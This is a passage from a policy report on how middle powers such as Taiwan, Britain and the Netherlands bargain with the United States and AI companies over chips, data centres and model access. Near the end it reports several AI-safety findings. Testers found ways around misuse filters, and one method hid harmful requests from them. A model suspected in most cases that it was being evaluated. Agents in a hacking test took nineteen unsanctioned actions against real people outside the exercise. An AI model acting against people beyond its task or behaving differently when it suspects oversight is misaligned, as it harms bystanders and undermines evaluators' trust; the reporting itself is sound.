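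Critics in the United States worry about the shield's effect on their own country. *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (Goldstein 2026) warns that dependence on the island's chips could trap the United States. In 2021, two American-based scholars, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded. The threat might deter China if it wanted the factories, but would not if it mainly wanted the island.

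Taiwan's "silicon shield" probably strengthens deterrence somewhat, because it gives Washington a practical reason to care about Taiwan. The same reason leads American officials to want chip factories in Arizona.

### Arizona and the newest process

TSMC pledged $12 billion for its first Arizona plant in 2020. It had raised its total pledge to $165 billion by March 2025, and raised it again to $265 billion in July 2026. At a ceremony for the fifth factory on 4 December, President Trump announced a total of $365 billion. TSMC then told Reuters that it had added nothing since July, according to 凤凰网's *台积电否认对美追加1000亿美元投资* (2026). A White House official stood by the $365 billion figure.

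TSMC plans to have 12 chipmaking and packaging plants and a research centre in Arizona. According to *川普喊3650億 台積電：仍2650億* (黃, 2026), the site already makes wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell processors, and TSMC can receive up to $6.6 billion in American grants. In 2025, before the latest expansion, TSMC expected Arizona to have about 30 per cent of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips.

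Taiwan tries to keep the newest chip technology at home. Officials describe an "N-2" rule, under which factories abroad must be at least two generations behind those in Taiwan. A 2025 amendment to Taiwan's industrial innovation law also lets the government refuse investments abroad that endanger national security. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026) reports that the government restated this aim on 16 July, the day TSMC announced its latest expansion.

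TSMC's next major process, A14, will soon test the rule. TSMC expects to start mass production in 2028, and Deutscher (2026) reports in *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* that the Arizona site will also use the process. If Taipei applies N-2 literally, A14 cannot go to Arizona until TSMC has two newer generations running in Taiwan, which could take until the 2030s. The American government will press for an earlier date.

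For now, moving factories abroad does not move the whole industry. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, argued in June that Taiwan's supply chain had no equal (Chen, 2026, *TSMC chairman dismisses rival cluster pushes, says Taiwan's supply chain remains unmatched*). He has an interest in reassuring people at home, but he is probably right for the next few years. Researchers in Taiwan develop new processes close to the factories and suppliers that put them into production, and Arizona will need time to build up the same experience.

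### What Taiwan got in the 2026 trade deal

In January 2026 Taiwan and the United States signed a deal on tariffs and chips. Taiwan offered at least $250 billion of direct investment by its companies and another $250 billion in state credit guarantees (Thompson Hine, 2026). In return, the United States capped its duties on Taiwanese goods at 15 per cent, down from 20, according to Baker McKenzie. Japan and South Korea, which do not make the world's most advanced processors, had already obtained the same 15 per cent rate.

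Taiwan won special quotas that exempt some of its chips from a tariff the United States is preparing under Section 232, a law that allows duties on national-security grounds. According to Supply Chain Dive, a Taiwanese company building a factory in the United States may import up to 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity tariff-free during construction, and up to 1.5 times its capacity afterwards.

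A company building a US factory designed for 20,000 wafers a month could import the equivalent of 50,000 a month free of duty during construction and 30,000 once the factory opened. The factory would then add its own 20,000, so the duty-free supply would stay at 50,000, but 40 per cent of it would come from the United States. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, wants to bring the same share of Taiwan's chip supply chain to America. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, has called that impossible.

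The quotas are valuable only if Taiwan gets them before the tariff starts. 中央社's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026) reports that in June Cheng was still asking Washington to settle the quotas first, and said of the tariff, "the later the better".

The general tariff is also unsettled. The US Supreme Court struck down the "reciprocal" duties, and the administration is replacing them under Section 301, a law against unfair trade practices. A 10 per cent rate on some Taiwanese goods was due to start in July, pending an investigation into excess industrial capacity (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final*, 2026). In late November, after Trump proposed new duties on 14 trading partners, Taiwan's government was confident that the agreed 15 per cent would hold, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

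TSMC is building its fifth Arizona factory while Taiwan waits to learn its tariff rate. This is a weak bargain for an island that supposedly holds the world's most important chokepoint, because a factory is hard to take back and a government can change a tariff in a day. Taiwan most likely accepts it because it also depends on American weapons and support against China.

### Why Washington has a veto over foreign machines

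American export law applies to many products that American companies did not make. A foreign machine is normally covered if American parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value, but for some chipmaking equipment a single American part is enough. Under the foreign direct product rule, a machine or chip with no American parts can also be covered if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment to produce it.

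Almost all advanced chips meet this definition, because designers use American software from Synopsys or Cadence and TSMC's factories use machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. In 2020 the United States extended the rule to chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, which had provided about 14 per cent of TSMC's revenue the year before. Because of the rule, TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders in May and stopped deliveries in September, although neither company is American.

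ASML is exposed in the same way, because it makes the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego. The Dutch government licensed the export of one of these machines to China in 2018, but let the licence lapse in 2019 after American officials lobbied against the sale. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

Washington then asked for more, and in 2023 the Netherlands began to require licences for some of ASML's older deep-ultraviolet machines. It later revoked part of a licence for deliveries already planned. These concessions were costly because China provided more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024. By adopting its own controls, the Dutch government kept formal control of the decision and won an exemption from a stricter American rule in December 2024. It is not known to have received anything else in return.

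The United States can forbid ASML or TSMC to sell to a customer, but the law that gives it this veto cannot force them to sell to American customers. If they refused to, the United States could withhold spare parts, software updates and engineers, and a chip factory soon loses output without maintenance. This threat is stronger than the veto, and it makes an open embargo very risky for all four producers.

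### What happened when governments used chokepoints

In July 2019, Japan used its position in chip materials to put pressure on South Korea. It began requiring individual licences to export three materials there, including photoresists and the hydrogen fluoride used to clean and etch wafers. The Japanese government cited security, but the move followed Korean court rulings against Japanese companies over wartime forced labour. Japan had a dominant share of the market, legal control over exports and low costs from restricting them, but the Korean courts did not back down and the chip factories kept running.

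Samsung and SK Hynix drew on their stockpiles, obtained some photoresists through other routes and helped Korean suppliers make purer hydrogen fluoride. South Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride fell by more than four-fifths between 2018 and 2022. Japan lifted its export curbs in 2023 after relations improved, but by then its suppliers had permanently lost business. Japan kept its lead in photoresists, which are harder to copy, so how much a country hurts its own suppliers by using a chokepoint depends heavily on the product.

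The Nexperia dispute of 2025 involved much simpler chips. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, makes cheap components that carmakers use by the hundred. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, was on an American trade blacklist. On 30 September the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to take control of Nexperia's major decisions because it feared that Wingtech would move technology and production to China. A court soon suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive.

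China responded by banning exports from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan, which packaged about 70 per cent of the company's products. Honda cut production in North America, and other carmakers warned of stoppages. China began to allow exemptions in November, and the Dutch minister suspended the order on the 19th. Although the Netherlands had legal authority over the company, China controlled the factory where most of its chips were finished. The dispute between the Dutch headquarters and the Chinese factory continued after both governments had eased their measures.

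China's controls on rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets in motors, are the clearest success. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of the metals in reply to American tariffs, and Ford had to close a factory for a week in May. In October China announced much broader controls, including a rule similar to the American one for foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese material. Three weeks later Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to suspend the October measures for a year, while Washington lowered a tariff and suspended new export restrictions of its own.

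China met all four conditions. Its rare-earth exports are worth only a few billion dollars a year, so it could afford to stop them, and its economy is large enough to withstand retaliation. Taiwan, by contrast, would have to stop its most important industry.

In September 2025 Taiwan announced that chip exports to South Africa would require licences, after South Africa moved to downgrade Taiwan's representative office in Pretoria. It suspended the measure two days later when South Africa asked for talks. The episode shows that Taipei is willing to use chips for political ends, at least against a much weaker country that cannot retaliate, but it is little evidence of how Taipei would deal with Washington.

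### Threaten, stay quiet or become harder to replace?

The argument for open threats is that others may ignore a government's leverage if it never uses it. A limited measure, such as slower licences for new EUV machines, would harm the country imposing it less than a full embargo would, and could end as soon as access to a model returned. But customers would start looking for other suppliers at once, as the Korean chipmakers did. A threat from Taiwan would also undermine President Lai Ching-te's claim that it is a partner that "keeps its promises to supply the world", quoted in Taipei Times' *Taiwan’s chip prowess built on democracy, Lai says* (2026).

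Brookings recommends keeping these positions to encourage restraint on all sides. It warns that Washington could answer pressure with conditions on processor sales, stricter cloud contracts, chip tariffs or threats to security ties. This is sound advice for Taiwan and South Korea, which need American military protection. But depending on the United States without pressuring it did not stop the June directive, which also applied to Taiwanese and Dutch users.

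Others would build up this leverage before trying to use it. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, finds that chokepoints are useful in almost every future, and most useful if AI advances quickly and the best models stay far ahead of cheap ones. The policy writer Anton Leicht advises middle powers to invest in the bottlenecks they already hold, naming the Netherlands and Taiwan, and to use them early to bargain for access to models and processors, because he expects the terms to get worse. Some people object that advanced AI will help the great powers build these industries themselves, but Leicht doubts that they could do it everywhere at once while also racing each other.

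This is the most promising of the three courses, because research on the next lithography machine or memory chip pays for itself even if nobody ever makes a threat. It also makes American substitutes take longer to develop, though it does not stop the United States from looking for them. However, the companies may use the resulting power for themselves. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC was asserting its bargaining power more and more openly in October, but as a supplier dealing with its customers. If Taipei wants access to American models in return for TSMC's work, it will have to ask for that itself, preferably before it approves A14 for Arizona.

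## What do governments gain from hosting American data centres and signing with AI companies?

Many countries can offer American AI companies land and electricity, though few have anything as scarce as TSMC's chips. Governments that host data centres hope for investment and domestic computing power. Some also hope that a company with billions of dollars of equipment in their country will be slower to cut off their access. Several have signed memoranda with the same companies, mostly on using AI in public services and sharing information about its risks.

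### What the host gives and gets

The host provides a site, planning permission, a grid connection and often cheaper electricity or tax relief. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), published with the October Budget, sets out what Britain wants in return. Developers of "strategic" sites should pay the energy costs they create, fund a plan for the local community and contribute to the use of British AI hardware. The Treasury estimates that Britain needs 6 GW of AI data centres by 2030, partly to have "secure access to AI models locally".

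Six gigawatts of data-centre capacity, running constantly, would use about 53 terawatt-hours a year, a sixth of the electricity Britain now consumes. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate the capital cost of one gigawatt at nearly $40 billion, so 6 GW would cost about $240 billion. When President Trump visited in September 2025, American companies promised £31 billion ($42 billion), enough for roughly one gigawatt.

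The economic return is smaller than these sums suggest. Much of the money goes on imported chips and servers, and a finished data centre rarely employs more than a few hundred people. British tax law also lets companies deduct the full cost of most new equipment in the year they buy it. Since AI chips need replacing every few years, an operator that keeps reinvesting may pay little corporation tax for a long time. Access to computing power is the stronger argument for hosting, but that access depends on who controls the machines.

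### Why a data centre at home can still go dark

Suppose a British company owns a data centre in Essex, Microsoft rents it, and British hospitals use it to run an OpenAI model. Britain controls the planning permission and the power supply, but Microsoft and OpenAI must follow American law, and OpenAI controls the model's weights.

Under the US CLOUD Act, an American court could still order Microsoft to hand over the hospitals' data. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry that the company could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never reach American authorities without French consent. But the Act does not let those authorities switch off a data centre.

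Export controls and sanctions can stop the service. The June 2026 directive covered "in-country" transfers, so Anthropic would have needed a licence to serve Fable from a computer in London to a user in the same city. Woodward and Rogoyski note that companies using the models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same moment, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic, not the platforms. Restrictions from outside the United States can also stop a service. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, because of EU sanctions. It restored them within days, after Nayara went to court in Delhi.

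Chips are harder to withdraw because they keep working once installed, and Nvidia has said that they contain no kill switch. A government that took over a data centre in an emergency could run an open-weight model on them, but it could not run the closed model if the developer deleted the weights or withheld the keys. The United States could also block the next delivery of chips. It generally requires no licence to send Nvidia's processors to Britain, Japan or South Korea, but it does for the UAE, and it can attach conditions on who uses them. Chatham House concludes that data centres built by foreign firms bring "partial sovereignty gains", and these chips are the main part of the gain.

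### Promised and delivered

| Project | Promise | Latest firm position |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UK: OpenAI, Nscale, Nvidia | Up to 8,000 GPUs in early 2026, perhaps 31,000 later | Paused, April 2026 |
| Loughton, Essex: Nscale, Microsoft | 23,040 GPUs; 50 MW, perhaps 90 later | Microsoft left, October 2026 |
| Ulsan, South Korea: Amazon, SK | About $4 billion from Amazon; 103 MW by 2029 | Work began in 2025; first 41 MW due in 2027 |
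| OpenAI with SK and Samsung, South Korea | Two sites, starting at about 20 MW | Preliminary agreements, October 2025 |
| Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle in Japan | ¥2.26 trillion by 2027, $2.9 billion over two years and $8 billion over ten | Plans from 2024; no regular figures on spending |
| Stargate UAE: G42, OpenAI, Oracle and others | 1 GW on a 5 GW campus | First 200 MW due in 2026 |

OpenAI never placed a firm order for chips under Stargate UK. Computer Weekly quotes the British data-centre company Nscale as announcing that OpenAI would "explore" renting them. The only site named, Cobalt Park in the North East, already had about 35 MW of data centres, and nobody had applied to build more or started construction. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* that OpenAI apparently announced the project without visiting a key location.

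OpenAI blamed regulation and energy costs for the pause, and The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) identifies copyright rules for AI as the regulatory problem. But Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also cutting its spending plans before a stock-market listing. Britain's electricity was already expensive when OpenAI announced the project, so the company's own finances probably contributed a good deal to the pause.

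In September, Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) reported that the Loughton site might not get enough power from the grid this decade. Three weeks later Microsoft had withdrawn, and *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays* (Patrizio, 2026) attributes its departure to the delay. Nscale, which had planned to install more than four times as many chips as Isambard-AI has, is looking for alternatives, according to Radar Digital's *Microsoft exits Nscale AI project over power impasse* (2026). It has to do so without Microsoft, which DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex* describes as the intended anchor tenant, the large customer whose rent makes a site easier to finance.

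In December 2025 the British government credited the US–UK technology deal with helping to secure £24.25 billion of private investment "in November alone" (DSIT, 2025), a figure that includes money companies had promised but not yet spent. Official statistics, which count only actual spending, put investment in British digital infrastructure at £11.2 billion for all of 2025, 4 per cent less than in 2024 (Stan, 2026). Both totals can be right, because companies spread their commitments over several years, but the deal had produced no visible rise in spending by the end of 2025.

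In South Korea and Japan, the American companies have local reasons to build. SK, Amazon's partner at Ulsan, already runs data centres, and OpenAI needs memory chips from SK and Samsung for Stargate. In Japan, the cloud companies are expanding a business that already has many customers. These projects seem less likely to be dropped than one that depends on cheap power or a political announcement. But they will not reduce Japan's payments to foreign cloud companies, and the OpenAI sites in South Korea would start very small.

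### Conditions from Washington: the UAE and Britain

Stargate UAE is the largest of these projects and came with the most explicit American conditions. When the two governments announced the campus in May 2025, the UAE agreed to bring its security rules closer to America's and prevent the diversion of chips. It also agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it hosts. Woodward and Rogoyski add that it accepted limits on its cooperation with China.

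The first reported licences for chips followed only in the autumn. In November 2025 Washington authorised G42, the Abu Dhabi company building the campus, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At the planned ratio of power to chips in Loughton, these would need about 76 MW:

35,000 × (50 MW / 23,040) ≈ 76 MW

That is less than two-fifths of the first 200 MW, although American companies in the UAE can get their own licences. The UAE is likely to get far more computing power than Britain, but the United States can slow the project at each new delivery.

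Britain's deal looked more equal. Its memorandum of understanding with the United States, signed on 18 September 2025, covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. The two governments intend to promote exports of the "full stack of chips, data centers, and models". The memorandum creates no legal obligations, commits no money, and takes effect only alongside substantive progress on a wider trade deal.

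The US government used that last condition within three months. Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025) reports that, according to British officials, the Americans wanted concessions in other areas of trade. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, demanded "substantial progress" in the trade talks first, according to TRT World. The main disputes were over food standards, online safety rules and the Digital Services Tax, which takes 2 per cent of what large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users.

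*The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes the deal as still only partly revived in late October. Talks had resumed by February, but not on the tax or online safety. Andy Burnham's government has said it is willing to discuss the tax, which raises roughly £800 million a year. Giving it up for investment that companies remain free to cancel would be a poor exchange, unless Washington also lowered tariffs or made a firm offer on access to models. So far the deal has mainly given the American government something to withhold, although it was supposed to tie American companies to Britain.

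### The agreements with developers

Britain has signed more agreements with AI companies than most middle powers. The first of its four main ones, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), mostly concerns online public services and research into AI risks. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) adds defence, and DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) adds data centres. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) is the most specific and runs for 36 months. Japan's AI safety institute signed with Anthropic in October 2025, and the Australian Government (2026) did so on 1 April.

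OpenAI for Countries, launched in May 2025, is a standard offer to governments. OpenAI offers to help build local data centres and adapt ChatGPT to the country, while the partner helps pay and invests in the wider Stargate network. OpenAI coordinates these projects with the US government from the start.

| Agreement | Government's part | Company's part | Binding? | Guaranteed access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
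| UK–Anthropic, February 2025 | Explore AI for public services; joint risk research | Expertise, tools for start-ups and universities, data on AI use | No | No |
| UK–Cohere, June 2025 | Explore AI in departments and defence | Models and support for research fellows | No | No; fellows only are to get access |
| UK–OpenAI, July 2025 | Explore a role for OpenAI in AI Growth Zones | Help with infrastructure plans; technical information | No | No |
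| UK–Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Joint work on laboratories, datasets and security | Priority access to science tools, and to frontier models for government testers | No | No; priority for scientists and testers |
| Japan's safety institute–Anthropic, October 2025 | Joint work on evaluation | Joint work on evaluation | No binding terms announced | None announced |
| Australia–Anthropic, April 2026 | Cooperation on safety and infrastructure planning | Follow Australia's data-centre expectations; share data on AI use | No | No |
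| OpenAI for Countries, from May 2025 | Co-finance data centres, invest in Stargate | Local capacity, adapted ChatGPT | Depends on later contracts | Not in the general offer |

The British department that signed all four memoranda no longer exists. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind from London, signed DeepMind's memorandum, but the contracting party is Google LLC of Mountain View, California.

Such loose terms are normal in these agreements, even with a domestic company. BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses* describes Canada's memorandum with Cohere, a Canadian developer, as non-binding. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025), the memorandum was meant to "explore opportunities" for AI in public administration. Loose terms also benefit governments, which can still buy from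 a competitor.

Some of these agreements have led to actual projects. After signing its memorandum, Britain chose Anthropic to help build and test an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with advice for job seekers. The service may be useful, but a government could have commissioned it through an ordinary tender.

### What the papers were worth in June 2026

Signing agreements with AI companies did not protect countries' access to models. Anthropic had agreements with Britain, Japan and Australia, but users in all three countries lost access to Mythos and Fable along with everyone else. Australia's agreement was ten weeks old and described the country as a "trusted partner". Four days before the directive, the UK government published another agreement, the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and ElevenLabs on AI opportunities* (2026), with a company best known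 for synthetic voices.

Stronger contract wording would hardly have helped, because a company cannot lawfully keep a promise that its own government forbids, and commercial contracts usually excuse a supplier in that position. It might have brought a refund, but not the model. Only Washington could have promised an exemption from the directive, and the one document it had signed with Britain, the technology deal, contained no such promise and was not in operation. The deal's 180-day notice period for termination, which applies unless the two governments agree on another date, also offered little protection because the directive took effect at once.

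### Can hosting buy guaranteed access?

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, argues that middle powers should build secure data centres with frontier developers in return for guaranteed access to their models. The arrangement would also strengthen the developers' position against the US government, which Forethought says had threatened to destroy Anthropic in a dispute over mass surveillance. Forethought recommends that middle powers adopt AI widely, so that the companies would lose more customers if access were cut off.

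This argument has some merit, and Woodward and Rogoyski likewise expect growing foreign revenue to make American companies reluctant to withdraw their services. But they conclude from the June directive that a government order can override commercial interests, and in that case Anthropic was already reluctant to withdraw its services. An American company would still be subject to American law if it used a data centre abroad. Washington could also forbid the company to send the weights of its best models abroad, and would have more reason to do so if the company were moving them to escape American control.

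A host government's leverage also depends on the size of the data centre. Woodward and Rogoyski call a cluster of 100,000 GPUs the working unit of frontier AI in 2026, and the first stage of Stargate UK would have had 8,000. A developer could easily replace that capacity elsewhere, but would struggle to replace a five-gigawatt campus. Chatham House thinks energy may become the main limit on AI by 2030 and give middle powers their greatest potential leverage. That is encouraging for Canada or the Gulf states, but Britain, where electricity is expensive, would need subsidies to reach the same position.

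In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described an "obsolescing bargain" in mining and oil, in which a foreign investor has more bargaining power than the host country until it has built the mine, and less afterwards. Data centres fit this pattern only partly, because the building stays but the chips lose much of their value within a few years, and the host then needs the company to invest again.

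Leicht's *Import Imperatives* focuses on the contracts. An importing country faces three risks: rising prices, a supplier that diverts scarce computing power to other customers, and a complete cutoff. Leicht recommends software that works with several models to guard against rising prices, and data centres spread across different countries to guard against diversion. To prepare for a cutoff, a country needs secure domestic computing for its most sensitive work and a second-rank developer among its allies, such as Mistral, as a fallback. Leicht finds most Stargate deals too limited to supply a whole economy, and thinks the US–UK deal came closest to the right model. That is generous to the US–UK deal, since its text addresses none of the three risks.

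A host government could at least ask for a share of the hardware. If a site like Loughton had to let the state use a tenth of its chips when the tenant stopped serving local customers, the government could run open-weight models on about 2,300 modern GPUs. That would keep essential services running, though it would not replace Fable, and it would not depend on a promise that Washington can overrule. Governments are most likely to get such a clause if they ask before granting the permits.

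### The costs of hosting

If a tenant withdraws after the network company has built new lines for its data centre, other electricity customers may also have to pay for them. The Treasury expects data centres to lower everyone else's bills by spreading the fixed costs of the electricity system over more users. This works if the grid has spare capacity or the tenant stays long enough to pay for the new lines. The covenant therefore calls for credible commitments from developers on the grid capacity they request. Kirkwood reports that public opinion in Britain is largely against the new data centres, so governments may also lose public support before any benefits arrive.

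Another drawback is dependence. Fattahi (2025), in *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal*, warns that relying on American cloud companies leads to lock-in, where customers find it too expensive to move their data and software elsewhere. Tech Policy Press' *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech With New OpenAI Partnership* describes the memoranda as embedding these companies in public institutions, and mentions Google's free training for civil servants. The training is useful, but if staff know only one company's tools, the government has a reason to keep buying them, even with the clause that leaves future purchases open.

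Britain also has a problem because it tests the models of companies whose investment it wants. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* suggests that regulators who depend on OpenAI's products may be more inclined to favour it. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* announces shared data and joint publications with a company whose frontier models the institute tests. Close contact helps the testers understand the models, and there is no evidence that it has softened their findings. But the conflict-of-interest clause in the DeepMind memorandum covers only government purchases, not testing. The Cabinet Office has taken over both AI strategy and the institute from DSIT, so one department is still responsible for both attracting the companies and judging whether their models are safe.

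## Do safety institutes, summits and rules give influence over AI companies?

A country without a frontier AI developer can still test frontier models, bring governments and companies together, and regulate models sold within its borders. This costs far less than building chip factories or hosting data centres. Britain has invested most in testing, through its AI Security Institute (AISI). Developers have fixed weaknesses that its testers found, but the institute cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

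### Britain's AI Security Institute

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of AI development was "surprising even to them", according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). He announced the institute that November at a summit at Bletchley Park.

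The UK's AI Safety Institute took over a task force with £100 million to spend, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff, some of them recruited from the companies whose models they test. In 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute to stress crime and national security. The October 2026 Budget added £120 million.

Before a release, a developer typically lets a safety institute test a nearly finished model on the company's own servers. The testers give the model tasks in fields such as hacking and biology. The developer may switch off the filters that make the model refuse requests, so that the testers can measure the most it could do. The institute separately tests how easily a user could get round those filters. It then reports to the developer, which decides what to fix and when to release the model. The institute does not usually receive the model's weights, and it has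 no legal right to see a model.

### Mythos, Kimi K3 and models that suspect a test

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test from April 2026. In the first, a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025.

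The second was The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network with a 32-step attack. The institute estimates a human would need 20 hours to complete the attack. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt.

| Model | Complete attacks in ten attempts | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 | 22 |
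| Newer Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 6 | – |
| Leading American models, July 2026 | 6 and 7 for the best two | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1 | 17 |
| GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model | – | 11 |

The simulated network has no defenders, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks to which someone had already given it access. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulation of industrial systems, in three of ten attempts. The first version had failed to solve it. The newer version's better score on The Last Ones is weaker evidence of progress. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still get at least six of their nine combined successes by luck almost one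 time in five.

The institute has underestimated how fast AI's cyber capabilities are growing. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that they were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend.

The institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published the results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) adds a test based on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2.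 Kimi K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the scores overstate how much help ordinary customers would get from those models. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot later released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The assessment gave defenders some warning, but no government can withdraw the model now that its weights are public.

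Tests like these are harder to interpret if a model suspects that it is being tested. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Good behaviour in the test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour in an office, where the model may not expect anyone to be checking, though the finding does not prove that Mythos behaved better because of its suspicion.

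### Did any finding change a product?

The best documented cases of influence concern safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that the British testers had sent it more than a dozen reports of ways to get round its protections against biological misuse, and that some had led to engineering fixes. Anthropic wrote the same month that government testers had found a general method of hiding harmful requests from its filters. Anthropic redesigned its filter system instead of blocking only that method.

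These changes affected products that millions of people use, but they were easy for the companies to accept, since a developer wants to know about a weakness in its filters before criminals do. No published case shows the institute persuading a developer to cancel a release or delay it for long. There might be unpublished cases, because the companies and the institute choose what to disclose.

### Access depends on Washington as well

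In September 2026, Anthropic left the institute out of its pre-release testing for the first time, with Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models in future.

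The reason became clearer two weeks later, when *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American officials had examined them. A senior official explained the policy by saying, "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had no legal duty to Britain that it could cite against the request.

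On 12 October the British government announced that the institute would keep its early access, which Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had lobbied for. He was "very confident" about testing the latest models, but when asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). The test of Mythos 5.2 shows that access returned. Persuasion worked within three weeks of the first reports, a better result than Britain got when it reportedly sought an exemption from the June directive.

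Even with access, the institute could not have run its riskiest cyber tests on Mythos 5.1 that September, because it had paused them. In August it had disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people outside the exercise. The agents had been given internet access to imitate a real attacker's tools. Schwab and colleagues report nineteen unsanctioned actions across ten test runs. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes live monitoring and tighter limits on internet use, which let the institute resume most testing around 1 October.

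### The letter to Andy Burnham

The institute's influence on its own government is easier to see. On 29 November its directors sent the prime minister a four-page warning (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Their main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. They wrote that this "has come a lot closer in recent months" because companies increasingly use AI to develop their next models.

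The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could outgrow people's ability to control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also quotes their judgement that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Although a publicly funded institute has some interest in warning of danger, its staff see models before almost any other government body does, and they stated their uncertainty openly.

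Burnham published the letter the next day and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his plan for a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The compact would require human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and protection against misuse. The institute is to publish draft standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

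The plan gives the institute no new powers. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing. A compact that includes the United States and China would be worth much more than another British memorandum, but China would have to accept outside checks on its developers, and the United States has just tried to put its own checks first.

### Five smaller institutes and a network

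| | Institute began | Home | Announced money | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | State information-technology agency | No single figure | Guides to evaluation and simulated attacks |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million for the host centre | Joint tests in several languages |
| South Korea | November 2024 | State electronics research institute | No single figure | Testing and research, with a basis in the AI Basic Act |
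| Canada | November 2024 | Federal industry department | C$50 million | Safety research, partly through CIFAR |
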